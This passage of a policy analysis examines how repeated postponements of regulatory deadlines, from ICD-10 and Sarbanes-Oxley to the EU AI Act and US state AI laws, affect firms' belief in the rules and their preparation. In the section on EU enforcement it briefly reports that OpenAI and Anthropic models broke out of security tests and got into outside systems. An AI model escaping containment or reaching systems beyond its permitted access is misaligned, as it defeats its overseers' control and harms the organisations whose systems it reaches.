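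Either practices were readier than they told WEDI, or they caught up quickly once they were sure of the date. They had some reason to be sure, because the previous delay had been part of a bill on doctors' Medicare pay, and when Congress passed a permanent fix for that pay in April 2015, it left ICD-10 alone. Hospitals and insurers that had already spent money on the new codes were also lobbying hard against a third delay. Medicare made the date easier to meet by promising that, for a year, it would not reject doctors' claims just because a code in the right family wasn't specific enough. So a rule can lose a good deal of credibility, with measurable effects on preparation, and still start without much trouble.

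### Small-company audits and car exhausts: dropped and weakened

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 404 requires a listed company's managers to assess its internal controls, the procedures that prevent errors and fraud in its accounts. Under section 404(b), an outside auditor must also report on those controls. Large companies began complying in late 2004, at a far higher cost than regulators had expected.

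Small companies, meaning those with less than $75 million of publicly held shares, were supposed to follow in 2005. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) postponed the start date for their auditors' reports six times, to July 2005, July 2006, July 2007, December 2008, December 2009 and finally fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2010. At various times, the SEC was waiting for guidance suited to small companies, a cheaper auditing standard and the results of its own study of costs and benefits.

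When the SEC announced the last of these dates in October 2009, it said it would grant no further extensions. It kept that promise, but in July 2010, about five weeks after the final start date and before the first reports were due, Congress permanently exempted small companies in the Dodd-Frank Act. A company that had hired auditors early because of the SEC's assurance was right that the SEC would not extend the deadline again, but wrong to assume that the requirement would remain.

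In the worked example of a firm and a soft government, six delays in a row reduce expected enforcement to about 0.20, barely above the rate at which a soft government keeps its dates. Small companies that therefore doubted the audit requirement would be enforced were right. But the delays may not have caused its cancellation. The SEC kept postponing the audits because it was unsure they were worth their cost for small companies, and Congress cancelled them for the same reason. Because that doubt persisted, the requirement might well have been cancelled after two delays instead of six. Small companies' managers still have to make their own assessments under section 404, as they have since fiscal years ending in December 2007. Early work on internal controls was therefore of some use even without the auditor's report, and the share s in the preparation formula represents this kind of remaining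 value.

The car emission limits are harder to classify. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 90 percent by the 1975 model year, and nitrogen oxides by the same proportion by 1976. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) calls the Act probably the most famous "technology-forcing" law in US history, because it set standards that no existing technology could meet. The Act also allowed the head of the EPA to suspend a limit for one year if, among other conditions, the carmakers had tried in good faith to meet it and the technology was not available.

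The carmakers applied for a one-year delay in 1972, and the EPA refused. They went to court, which told the agency to reconsider, and in April 1973 it granted the delay. Congress added another year in 1974, after the oil embargo. In 1975, the EPA suspended the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits again because it feared that the new catalytic converters would give off sulfuric acid. By the summer of 1977, carmakers were starting to build 1978 models that they could not legally sell, and in August Congress amended the law to move the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981. It also raised the nitrogen oxide limit from the original 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0, effective in 1981. Carmakers did not have to meet the 0.4 limit until the mid-1990s.

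The endgame in 1977 fits Yao's model, in which carmakers gain by being unready. But carmakers had made progress by then. When the EPA granted the first suspension, it set interim limits that were tougher than the existing ones, and most American cars had catalytic converters from the 1975 model year. Johnson concludes that carmakers would probably not have tackled emissions without regulation, and that engineers then carried the work much further than anyone had planned. A company reading this history in 1978 might have concluded that the EPA's deadlines could be postponed but that its limits would still get stricter.

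Johnson also notes that in the 1970s even companies facing regulation demanded that the government settle the rules, and that uncertainty could seem a greater threat than the rules themselves. Companies may soon make that complaint again. In May 2026, EPA (2026) proposed to delay the current limits on car pollutants from model year 2027 to 2029 while it reconsiders whether to change them. Delaying the limits while reconsidering them gives carmakers almost no reason to prepare for them. The delay is also legally risky. Sidley's *EPA Proposes Two-Year Delay of Biden-Era Vehicle Emissions Standards* points out that a federal appeals court struck down two earlier delays by the agency in other areas.

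### British border checks and European forests: ready for nothing

When the UK left the EU's single market, it needed to check animal and plant products arriving from the EU as it did those from elsewhere. It planned to start on 1 January 2021. The EU began full checks on British goods that day, but the UK postponed its own. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, counted five postponements in *The UK border* (2024).

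| Announced | New dates for the remaining checks | Reason or occasion |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | October 2021 to March 2022 | Recovery from Covid-19 |
| September 2021 | January to July 2022 | Various pressures on businesses |
| April 2022 | End of 2023 | A complete rethink of the system |
| April 2023 | October 2023 to October 2024 | Draft of the new system |
| August 2023 | January to October 2024 | Final version of the new system |

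The count leaves out an earlier change in June 2020, because the UK was still in its transition period then.

In most of the theory so far, firms waste money on preparation, but here it was largely the state that did. The government spent £62 million on two sites at Dover and then decided it did not need them. The tax authority spent £258 million building and running eight temporary border facilities for extra demand that did not fully materialize. Port health authorities hired about 520 people to carry out checks but did not need 370 of them. Some of the 370 moved to other jobs, and the rest lost their jobs or left when their contracts ended.

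Expected enforcement depends on a government's capacity as well as its will. A government that lets go of two thirds of its inspectors has to recruit again before it can enforce the next deadline, so anyone who knows this should lower their estimate of p even if they fully trust its intentions. Early in 2024, the Cabinet Office rated readiness for that April's checks only "amber", partly because of doubts that local authorities had the capacity to carry them out. Meanwhile, officials were inspecting high-risk goods at their destinations. In September 2022 they were completing less than half of the required checks on plants and less than 10 percent of those on live animals, and the rates were similar in March 2024.

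Bodies representing businesses and ports told the auditors that late announcements and an uncertain timetable had made it harder to prepare. The auditors don't say how many traders were ready before or after each delay, so the size of this effect is unknown. When health certificates for medium-risk goods became compulsory in January 2024, officials saw little disruption at the border, which suggests that enough traders and European vets were ready. The delays also gave the government time to redesign the system, which should cost traders £469 million a year, compared with £983 million for the original. Enforcing the July 2022 date would have imposed a more expensive system than the government now thinks necessary.

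Most of the remaining checks started in April 2024. In June 2025, however, a new UK government extended the exemption for medium-risk fruit and vegetables from July 2025 to the end of January 2027, because it had agreed to negotiate a food and plant deal with the EU. It also suspended planned checks on live animals and on some goods from Ireland. *Border control post and control point operators*, the UK government's guidance for border posts, says the deal is due to take effect in mid-2027 and will remove routine checks on EU food and plants. A fruit importer that ignored every announcement since 2021 will probably never have needed to prepare. The Grocer reported that the importers' trade body called the 2025 decision a "victory" that avoided £200 million in costs.

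The EU has so far postponed its deforestation regulation less often, and for a narrower reason. The regulation covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soya and wood, along with products made from them, such as chocolate. Companies may sell these in the EU only if production was legal and caused no deforestation, and someone in the supply chain must file a statement confirming this in an EU database. The maximum fine is at least 4 percent of a company's EU turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Deforestation Regulation officially postponed again* (2025).

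The EU deforestation regulation came into force in June 2023 and should have applied to larger companies from 30 December 2024. That month, the EU postponed the date by a year after companies and trading partners asked for more time. In September 2025 the Commission said it wanted another year, mainly because it doubted that its database could handle the load, as the law firm CMS's *EU deforestation regulation (EUDR) proposed delay* explained. Legislators agreed in December 2025, the month the rule had been due to start.

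Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé and other companies that had prepared for the deadline protested to the Commission that they had invested "in good faith that the European legislative framework and timeline were reliable", and that the proposed delay undermined trust in the EU's regulatory commitments (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Ferrero, Mars, Nestlé & other companies from across commodities warn against another delay*, 2025). Environmental groups argued in a letter published by WWF (2025) that the proposal rewarded laggards. The companies' objection is the same hold-up complaint that European carmakers made over fleet emissions, and they had a similar interest in making it.

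Evidence on what companies did next is more encouraging, but fairly weak. Coolset's *EUDR postponement*, a survey by a vendor of compliance software, found that 91 percent of companies said they were continuing to prepare despite the proposed delay, while 69 percent were concerned about the direction of EU regulation. If this is right, trust fell but preparation barely changed, as the preparation formula predicts for firms well above their cut-offs. But companies that answer a compliance vendor's survey are likely to be more committed to compliance than average. The delay was also still only a proposal, so stopping work three months before the deadline would have been risky.

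Public documents are consistent with this. Forest 500, an annual review of companies whose supply chains put forests at risk, found that more than a quarter reported new kinds of action in 2025. Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) quotes one of its researchers as saying that companies are obviously "getting ready". Sixty-eight of the companies reviewed, or 14 percent, cited the regulation in documents about their deforestation commitments. These are large companies with reputations to protect, and many would want to trace their cocoa even without the regulation, so a small timber importer might behave quite differently.

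A third delay looked possible because legislators had ordered a review of the law by April 2026. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Companies, NGOs and multi-stakeholder organisations urge Commission not to reopen EUDR* (2026), companies and campaigners again asked the Commission to leave the law unchanged. The European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026), published that May, proposed no further changes to the legal text and estimated that simplification had cut yearly compliance costs by about 75 percent from their original level. Companies that prepared for the first version had therefore prepared for a much more demanding rule than the one they will face.

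Confidence in the date seems to have recovered since. *New January 1 EU deforestation regulations launch looks set in stone* (Condon, 2026) reported that a September webinar for Australian exporters appeared to have removed any doubt that the rules would go ahead. As of 30 October 2026, the rules were still due to take effect on 30 December, according to Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026). The smallest businesses have until June 2027 for most products.

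### A date that held without readiness

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, became law in the spring of 2016 and applied from 25 May 2018. The EU did not postpone that date, but this alone doesn't show that firms were ready.

Many companies were not ready when the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply in May 2018. In a Ponemon Institute survey that spring, only about half of companies expected to comply by the deadline. A few weeks after it, the privacy company TrustArc surveyed 600 professionals in the US, the UK and the rest of the EU about their firms' progress. Twenty percent said their firms complied, 53 percent were still working on it, and 27 percent had not started. Many regulators were also unprepared. In a Reuters survey just before the deadline, 17 of 24 data protection authorities said they lacked the money or would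 initially lack the legal powers to do their job.

Judged on readiness alone, the GDPR seemed as likely to be postponed as positive train control or ICD-10. But keeping its deadline had milder consequences. A railroad without the braking system might have had to stop its trains, and a carmaker whose engines were too polluting could not have sold its cars. A company with a poor privacy policy on 25 May 2018 kept trading and risked an investigation. Authorities could start with a few serious cases and leave the rest for later. The first very large fine, €50 million against Google in France, came in January 2019. Much of the law also restated duties that had existed in Europe since 1995, so even unready firms usually had some compliance measures in place.

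This suggests that a deadline is easier to keep when the regulator can enforce it gradually. The AI Act has some rules that allow this and some that don't. A company must complete a conformity assessment before it puts a new high-risk system on the market, so a company that isn't ready would have to hold back its product, as a carmaker would. The duties for general-purpose AI models are more like the GDPR, because a provider with incomplete documentation can keep its model on sale while officials ask questions. The EU postponed the high-risk rules and started the general-purpose duties on time, which fits the pattern, though two cases prove little.

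### What the comparison can bear

| Rule | Times the date moved | Conditions for getting more time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive train control | Once for all, then up to two more years for nearly every railroad | Hardware, spectrum, training and first operations in place | Fully in force in December 2020, five years late |
| ICD-10 codes | 2 | None | In force in October 2015, two years late |
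| Section 404(b), small companies | 6 | None | Cancelled in 2010 |
| 1970 car limits | 4 for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide | Good-faith effort, for the suspensions by the EPA; none for the delays by Congress | Two limits in force five to six years late; the third weakened until the mid-1990s |
| UK import checks | 5 by 2023, and more since for some goods | None | Partly in force since 2024; routine checks on EU goods due to end in 2027 |
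| EU deforestation regulation | 2 | None | Due on 30 December 2026 in a lighter form |
| GDPR | 0 | Not applicable | In force on time in May 2018 |

The table's apparent pattern, in which rules survive one or two delays and fail after four or more, is weak evidence that delays cause failure. A rule that nobody in power wants tends to be delayed repeatedly and then dropped, and the delays need not have caused it to be dropped. Railroads were late because the braking system was unfinished, and once engineers finished it, the reason for delay was gone. The SEC was late because it doubted that the audits were worthwhile, and more time did not resolve that doubt. In both cases the reason for the delay shaped the outcome, whether or not the delay itself changed anyone's beliefs.

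These histories also don't show whether attaching conditions to a postponement helps. Positive train control had the most detailed conditions and reached full enforcement, but Congress already meant to enforce the rule when it wrote them, and crash investigators were reminding it why the rule was needed. ICD-10 had no conditions and also reached full enforcement. Isolating the effect of the conditions on train control would require a similar rule with similar political support and no conditions, and these histories don't include one.

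Delays become famous when they are long, expensive or absurd. Hardly anyone remembers that the US put off the end of analog television by four months in 2009, then switched over in June. Americans were also supposed to need a new kind of secure identity card to board a domestic flight from 2008, but the government only began enforcing that in May 2025. Postponement can look harmless or hopeless depending on which kind of case is more common in the set. Nobody has a full list of postponed rules from which to draw a fair sample, so we can't estimate the odds for December 2027 from two enforced out of six.

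The six cases provide almost no evidence on whether a delay harms belief in other promises, because the surveys and audits focused on the delayed rule. Coolset's survey is a partial exception, since 69 percent of respondents worried about EU regulation in general. They answered at about the time the Commission was preparing to delay the AI Act too, but nobody asked them about that.

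## The record of AI laws: dates moved and dates kept

No AI law is old enough to have been postponed six times, as the small-company audit rule was. But several dates that EU legislators set in the AI Act in 2024 have now come due. Legislators kept some and moved others, so the two groups can be compared under one law, with the same institutions in charge and many of the same companies lobbying them.

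### "No stop the clock"

The EU AI Act's original timetable had four main steps. Bans on practices such as social scoring began on 2 February 2025, and duties for general-purpose AI models followed on 2 August 2025. The largest group of rules was due on 2 August 2026. It included the duties for high-risk systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, the duty to label deepfakes, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. The duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, were due on 2 August 2027.

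By June 2025 several governments wanted more time. IAPP (2025), a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reported that Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June and that the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years. Airbus, the French AI developer Mistral and other companies then signed an open letter asking for a two-year delay, and for no enforcement until practical standards and guidance existed. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, rejected the request on 4 July, saying there was "no stop the clock".

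The Commission's position was less settled than this sounded. Another of its spokespeople said of the simplification package planned for later that year that "all options remain open". According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), officials had also been running public consultations since April on problems in applying EU digital rules. Two of the three consultations had already closed when Regnier spoke.

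His statement accurately described the law as it stood that day, but as a forecast it was right only about general-purpose models. The duties for those models began on time, even though the code of practice meant to help developers comply had been due in May and came out only in July. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, four and a half months after his statement.

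### From a condition to a date

The Commission's proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support. Once the Commission decided that these were adequate, the duties would start six months later for firms in the listed fields and twelve months later for makers of regulated products. If the Commission never made that decision, the duties would still start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

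The Commission described its amendments as "technical in nature" and carried out no impact assessment, saying there were no policy options worth comparing. It did estimate that the whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million in administrative costs. But keeping the August 2026 date was surely an option, and an assessment could have compared the cost of keeping it with the cost of a delay to firms that had already prepared.

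Parliament adopted its first set of amendments on 26 March 2026. Negotiators expected to reach a deal with the member states in late April but failed because they disagreed about regulated products, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached a deal on 7 May. The deal dropped the link to standards and fixed the start dates at the two latest in the proposal, so the rules could no longer start earlier and firms had dates they could plan around.

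The remaining steps were formal but slow. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the text on 16 June. The member states approved it on 29 June. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

August 2026 remained the legal deadline for the eight months between the proposal and the day the delay became certain. A firm that had followed the law as written would have been almost finished preparing to comply by then.

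The main changes, as Cooley and the regulation set them out, were these.

| Duty | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in listed fields | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national sandbox, where firms can test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

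Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as a new date for high-risk systems used by public authorities. This overstates the delay, because the 2024 Act already gave older systems of this kind until then.

The extension for marking is much narrower than the others. Legislators allowed four months instead of the six the Commission had asked for, and only for systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026. Newer systems had to carry the marks at once (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

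Legislators were also firmer than the Commission on other points. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register a system in the EU database if they had concluded that it was exempt from the high-risk rules, but legislators kept that duty and simplified the form. The Commission also wanted to replace firms' duty on AI literacy with one on governments and itself, but legislators kept a weaker duty on firms. Treating the EU as a single promiser could therefore mislead predictions about 2027, because the Commission, which proposed the delay, was willing to give up more than the two bodies that had to approve it.

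### The authorities' own late work

The European Union, in the preamble to its amending regulation, attributes the delay to late standards and late national authorities. Both reasons are true, but public bodies, or bodies working at the Commission's request, had missed the deadlines for these.

| What was due | Who had to deliver it | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical standards for high-risk systems | European standards bodies | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
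| Code of practice for general-purpose models | Independent experts, organised by the Commission | May 2025 | Published in July 2025 |
| National authorities and contact points | Member states | 2 August 2025 | 8 of 27 contact points listed by March 2026 |
| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | Commission | 2 February 2026 | Missed |
| National sandboxes | Member states | 2 August 2026 | Legislators moved the deadline by a year |

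The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) took the figure for contact points from a list kept by the Commission. Some of the missing countries may have chosen an authority but not yet reported it. Even so, seven months after the deadline for publishing contact details, firms in most member states could not look up whom to call.

The final vote is weak evidence of the EU's resolve, because almost any government in its position in June 2026 would probably have postponed. Legislators could not produce the standards in six weeks. If the rules had applied without them, firms would have had to guess how to comply, and in some countries nobody would have been in place to correct their mistakes.

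But the same institutions had some control over the events that led to the delay. The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't deliver, and the preamble lists those as late too. Most governments that voted for more time had also been late, if the list of contact points is a fair guide. More determined institutions might have started on the common specifications in 2025, so any evidence of weak resolve comes from that year rather than from the final vote.

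The December 2027 deadline is fixed in the regulation, but it looks less secure because the work that has to come first belongs to bodies with a poor record on deadlines. Under the preamble, the Commission should have its support measures ready in time "to avoid further delays", but a preamble creates no enforceable duty. Some parts of the regulation are stricter. The Commission must publish guidance on overlaps with product safety law by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for products begin, and guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027, which leaves firms three months to use it.

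The Commission appears to be working toward the new timetable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft template for the fundamental rights assessments that some users of high-risk systems must carry out from December 2027. The comment period ends on 15 January 2027, nearly eleven months before the duty starts, which is a much longer margin than firms had the first time.

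### The dates that held

The year without fines for developers of general-purpose models ended on 2 August 2026, as planned, when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. This was a real test of whether the date would hold, because developers had lobbied against the Act and legislators could easily have added a few lines about those powers to a law already going through Parliament to postpone other parts of it. During the negotiations, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the proposed high-risk delay did not directly affect the Commission's powers.

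On 2 August, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, gained the power to demand information, test models and seek fines. From the same day, chatbot providers had to tell users they are dealing with an AI, and national authorities could enforce the bans, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* shows that the detailed procedure for testing models and imposing fines followed on 10 August. That eight-day delay was much shorter than the sixteen-month postponement.

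The AI Office had told developers not to expect a sudden change. In guidance published before the powers began, the European Commission called technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and said that one important thing would stay the same in August. A skeptic could have read that as continuing the grace period in practice.

The Office took a more formal step three weeks later, when it sent out requests for information on Monday 24 August. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in dealings with the Office. It is consistent with an interview reported on 26 August in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, in which the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission had used its powers for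 the first time "this week". AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) gives 1 September, but that is when the Commission announced that it had written to more than 30 companies.

The Office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too. The maximum fine for breaking the rules themselves is 3 percent of annual turnover.

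The timing makes these requests hard to interpret. In July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had broken out of a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share AI models, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during testing. Almost any regulator would have asked questions after that, even one reluctant to enforce the rules. The copyright requests are better evidence that the Office is willing to enforce them, because they had nothing to do with the hacking. Virkkunen said they went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. These are ordinary failures to comply, and the Office pursued them within a month of gaining the power to do so.

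In September Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said that the AI Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier also said that the Act was "fully enforced", which was wrong, because the start date for its longest chapter of duties, on high-risk systems, had just moved to the end of 2027.

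The Office then sent the two companies formal requests because it found the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the demand on 9 October, the day the Commission's panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on models that escape control. In November, according to Uuk's newsletter, the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were assessing the replies by 6 December and that formal investigations could open that month.

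Two things could still prevent a penalty. The first is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that it covers both incidents because they happened during tests. The Commission had promised guidance on the exemption in its November 2025 proposal, though mainly with medical research in mind. If the lawyers are right, developers will learn that the Office is willing to act but has no authority over the riskiest part of their work. They would then expect less enforcement for internal testing, but would have little new evidence about the Commission's resolve.

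The other is staff. Before the new powers began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The 2026 regulation added to the Office's work by making it supervise many AI systems whose developers also built the underlying models. The Commission estimated that this and other new tasks, as it had proposed them, would need 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom it could move from other work. As with the British port inspectors, a law can take effect on time without enough capacity to enforce it.

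### Colorado: delayed, then narrowed

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it that May with misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. His request gave companies a reason to doubt the law from the day he signed it.

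Colorado legislators failed to agree on a revision of the state's AI law in their regular 2025 session and again in a special session that August, when they postponed the law to June 2026 instead. The replacement they later agreed on, SB 26-189, is narrower and starts in January 2027. Litigation has further delayed enforcement, so the law may be in force for a while before the state can penalise anyone under it.

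Here legislators delayed the law before they weakened it, which is the order that people worried about the AI Act fear. But the delay probably didn't cause the weakening. The governor and the industry wanted a weaker law before the postponement, and legislators chose a delay because they couldn't yet agree on how to weaken it. The delay did keep the 2024 law from taking effect in February, and a legislature can more easily replace duties that nobody has started to perform than ones that companies already follow and some people have come to rely on.

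EU legislators said they needed time for standards, which the standards bodies are now writing, whereas Colorado's legislators needed time to rewrite their law. A company that asked why Colorado needed the extra months would have had a good idea that the law would change. If the EU standards are finished by the autumn of 2027 and someone still proposes a delay, firms should expect a weaker law to follow.

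The January date is also harder to move than the last one. It falls before the Colorado legislature's next regular session, so another postponement would require a special session, although legislators used one for the first postponement.

### South Korea, Britain and New York

South Korea kept the start date its legislators had set a year earlier and softened only the enforcement, through a grace period of "at least a year." The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, so the expected penalty for a large company is small even after the grace period ends. The open-ended wording also makes it hard to judge whether the government has kept its promise, because the ministry can extend the period well into 2027 without breaking its word. Firms, meanwhile, have no end date to prepare for.

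Britain has not set a date for its promised AI law. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which lists a government's plans for new laws, the incoming Labour government said it would seek to legislate for the developers of the most powerful AI models. More than two years later there is no such law. The government has not formally postponed anything, and companies have had nothing to prepare for, but the promise can hardly be as believable as it was in 2024. Counting only announced postponements would wrongly make Britain look more reliable than the EU, which has rules for these developers and is enforcing them.

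New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect ninety days after the governor's signature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that set the start at 1 January 2027 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Like Colorado, New York combined a delay with weaker terms, but it did so before the bill became law, when no company could yet have relied on the earlier date. The changes should therefore have done little harm to the state's credibility, as long as the January 2027 date holds.

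### Two records under one law

The EU kept its AI deadlines for the bans in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025 and the enforcement powers in August 2026, but it moved both deadlines for high-risk systems. How a firm should weigh this history depends on whether it treats the high-risk deadlines as part of the same record or as a separate one.

The earlier example of a firm government and a soft one shows roughly how much this matters. In that example, companies start by giving any date a 0.62 probability of being kept. Suppose they have since seen two dates kept for general-purpose models and one delay, counting the whole high-risk postponement as a single delay.

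| How companies read the record | Chance the next high-risk date holds | Chance the next general-purpose date holds |
|---|---|---|
| As two separate records | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| As one record | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The numbers are invented, but with two dates kept and one delayed, carry-over helps the credibility of the high-risk rules more than it hurts that of the general-purpose rules. The postponement could have badly damaged the credibility of the December 2027 date only if companies judge the two sets of rules separately, and in that case the damage is limited to the high-risk rules.

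There are good reasons to consider the general-purpose duties and the high-risk rules separately. A few large developers make most of the advanced models. Most of these developers have signed the code of practice, and one office in Brussels supervises them. The high-risk rules apply to thousands of firms under authorities in 27 countries, and the standards for them barely exist yet. The late code of practice did not stop the general-purpose duties from taking effect, because developers could manage without it for a few weeks. The missing standards were a much bigger obstacle for the high-risk rules. These differences explain the different outcomes at least as well as any difference in political will, and they will still exist in 2027.

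The kept dates were also easier to keep. Starting the general-purpose duties without fines required little of the Commission, and it has so far enforced them only by asking questions. A fine against OpenAI or Anthropic would be far stronger evidence, partly because the US government might object to it. This record also covers only what authorities did, so it doesn't show what companies believed or whether they worked less as a result.

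Few of the newer dates have come due, but several will soon.

| Date | What begins | Has the date moved before? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2026 | EU marking duty for older systems | Yes, by four months |
| 2 December 2026 | EU bans on AI for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | No |
| 1 January 2027 | Colorado's replacement law | Yes, under the law it replaced |
| 1 January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act | Only before it became law |
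| Late January 2027 at the earliest | Fines in South Korea | No fixed date |
| 2 August 2027 | EU duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 | No |
| 2 December 2027 | EU high-risk duties, listed fields | Yes, by sixteen months |
| 2 August 2028 | EU high-risk duties, regulated products | Yes, by a year |

The marking duty is the first of the EU's postponed deadlines to arrive, and it was not extended again. That is mildly encouraging, though a four-month extension for a technical change is much easier to keep to than a sixteen-month extension for a whole system of standards and regulators. Missing standards would be the earliest sign of another delay to the high-risk rules. The 2026 delay took eight months to go from a proposal to a law in force, and it took effect only just in time. A second delay on the same schedule would need a proposal by about April 2027, so if most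 of the standards are still missing that spring, firms will have reason to doubt the December 2027 deadline.

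## Surveys and testimony on how firms responded to the AI Act delay

No one appears to have published a survey of the same firms before and after the delay that covers whether they believed the AI Act's deadline or how much they were doing to meet it. The closest is a German survey series that uses a new sample of companies each year. Other evidence comes from a news report, a few readiness surveys and a lot of testimony, much of it from people who sell compliance advice or lobby for companies.

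### A slowdown before the law changed

The most direct report that firms reduced their compliance efforts comes from the regulatory news service MLex. In *What the EU AI Act delay means for the industry*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in January 2026 that the proposed delay was slowing companies' spending on compliance and unsettling the young AI governance profession, and that companies were moving resources to other work. This is journalism rather than a count, so it gives the direction of the change but not its size.

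In January the legal deadline was still August 2026, and Parliament had not yet voted on the proposed delay. Firms that slowed down expected to get more time, so they had come to think the August date was less likely to hold. This is decent evidence that proposing a delay makes firms less confident that the existing date will be enforced, and that some then prepare less.

A firm's decision to stop work in January is much weaker evidence that it doubted the December 2027 deadline. The Commission's proposal already named that month as the latest start date for the rules on high-risk systems in the listed fields, so a firm could have stopped because it believed the Commission.

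The trouble in the AI-governance profession could outlast the slowdown, because a company that moves its specialists to other projects has to find them again before the next deadline. British ports would face a similar problem with the inspectors they let go. Bertuzzi also reported that experts warned early movers gain an advantage, so companies might do better to keep preparing.

### Three surveys of readiness

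Surveys cited to show how unready firms are include Deloitte's *AI Act Survey 2024* (2024) and more recent figures from Vision Compliance (2026), a Zagreb advisory firm, and from Ethisphere (2026), which benchmarks corporate ethics and compliance programs.

| Survey | Who took part | What it measured | Result | Interest of the organiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, July–August 2024 | 500 German decision-makers who work with AI and had heard of the Act | Whether the company had a task force, department or project for the Act | 53.8% had none of these; 18.9% did not know | Sells advice on the Act |
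| Vision Compliance, published April 2026 | Its own clients in eight industries; it gave no number | The firm's assessment of clients' progress | 78% had taken no meaningful steps | Sells advice on the Act |
| Ethisphere, June–July 2026 | 134 organisations, mostly large and multinational | How prepared ethics and compliance teams were to answer questions about their own use of AI | 11% "very prepared"; almost a quarter unprepared | Promotes its benchmarking reports and tools |

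The surveys that produced the figures of 54 percent in 2024 and 78 percent in 2026 asked different people different questions, so they can't show that preparation collapsed after the proposed delay. Readiness was also low before the delay was proposed. In early 2024, 71 percent of the 180 EU organisations McKinsey surveyed said their AI risk governance was less than mature.

Deloitte was surveying firms when the Act entered into force, two years before the high-risk deadline, so a firm that needed ten months to prepare had no reason to have started. Respondents also judged their firms' readiness loosely. About 36 percent called their company well prepared, but only about 27 percent could name any of the listed measures. That gap is roughly the size of the survey's margin of error and may not be real, but even equal figures would give little reason to trust the self-ratings.

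The Vision Compliance figures come from closer to the deadline, after the Commission had proposed the delay but before legislators agreed on it. The sample is unusual because it consists of a compliance adviser's clients, who may have hired it because they were behind or may be more conscientious than most. Some 83 percent had no inventory of their AI systems, and 61 percent had no process for producing the technical documents that high-risk systems need. In theory, a firm that doubts a deadline should skip the documentation but keep an inventory, which is useful anyway. More of these clients lacked an inventory than lacked a documentation process. If the figures are right, they suggest inattention more than a calculated decision to wait for a delay, though some firms may have had documentation processes left over from data protection work.

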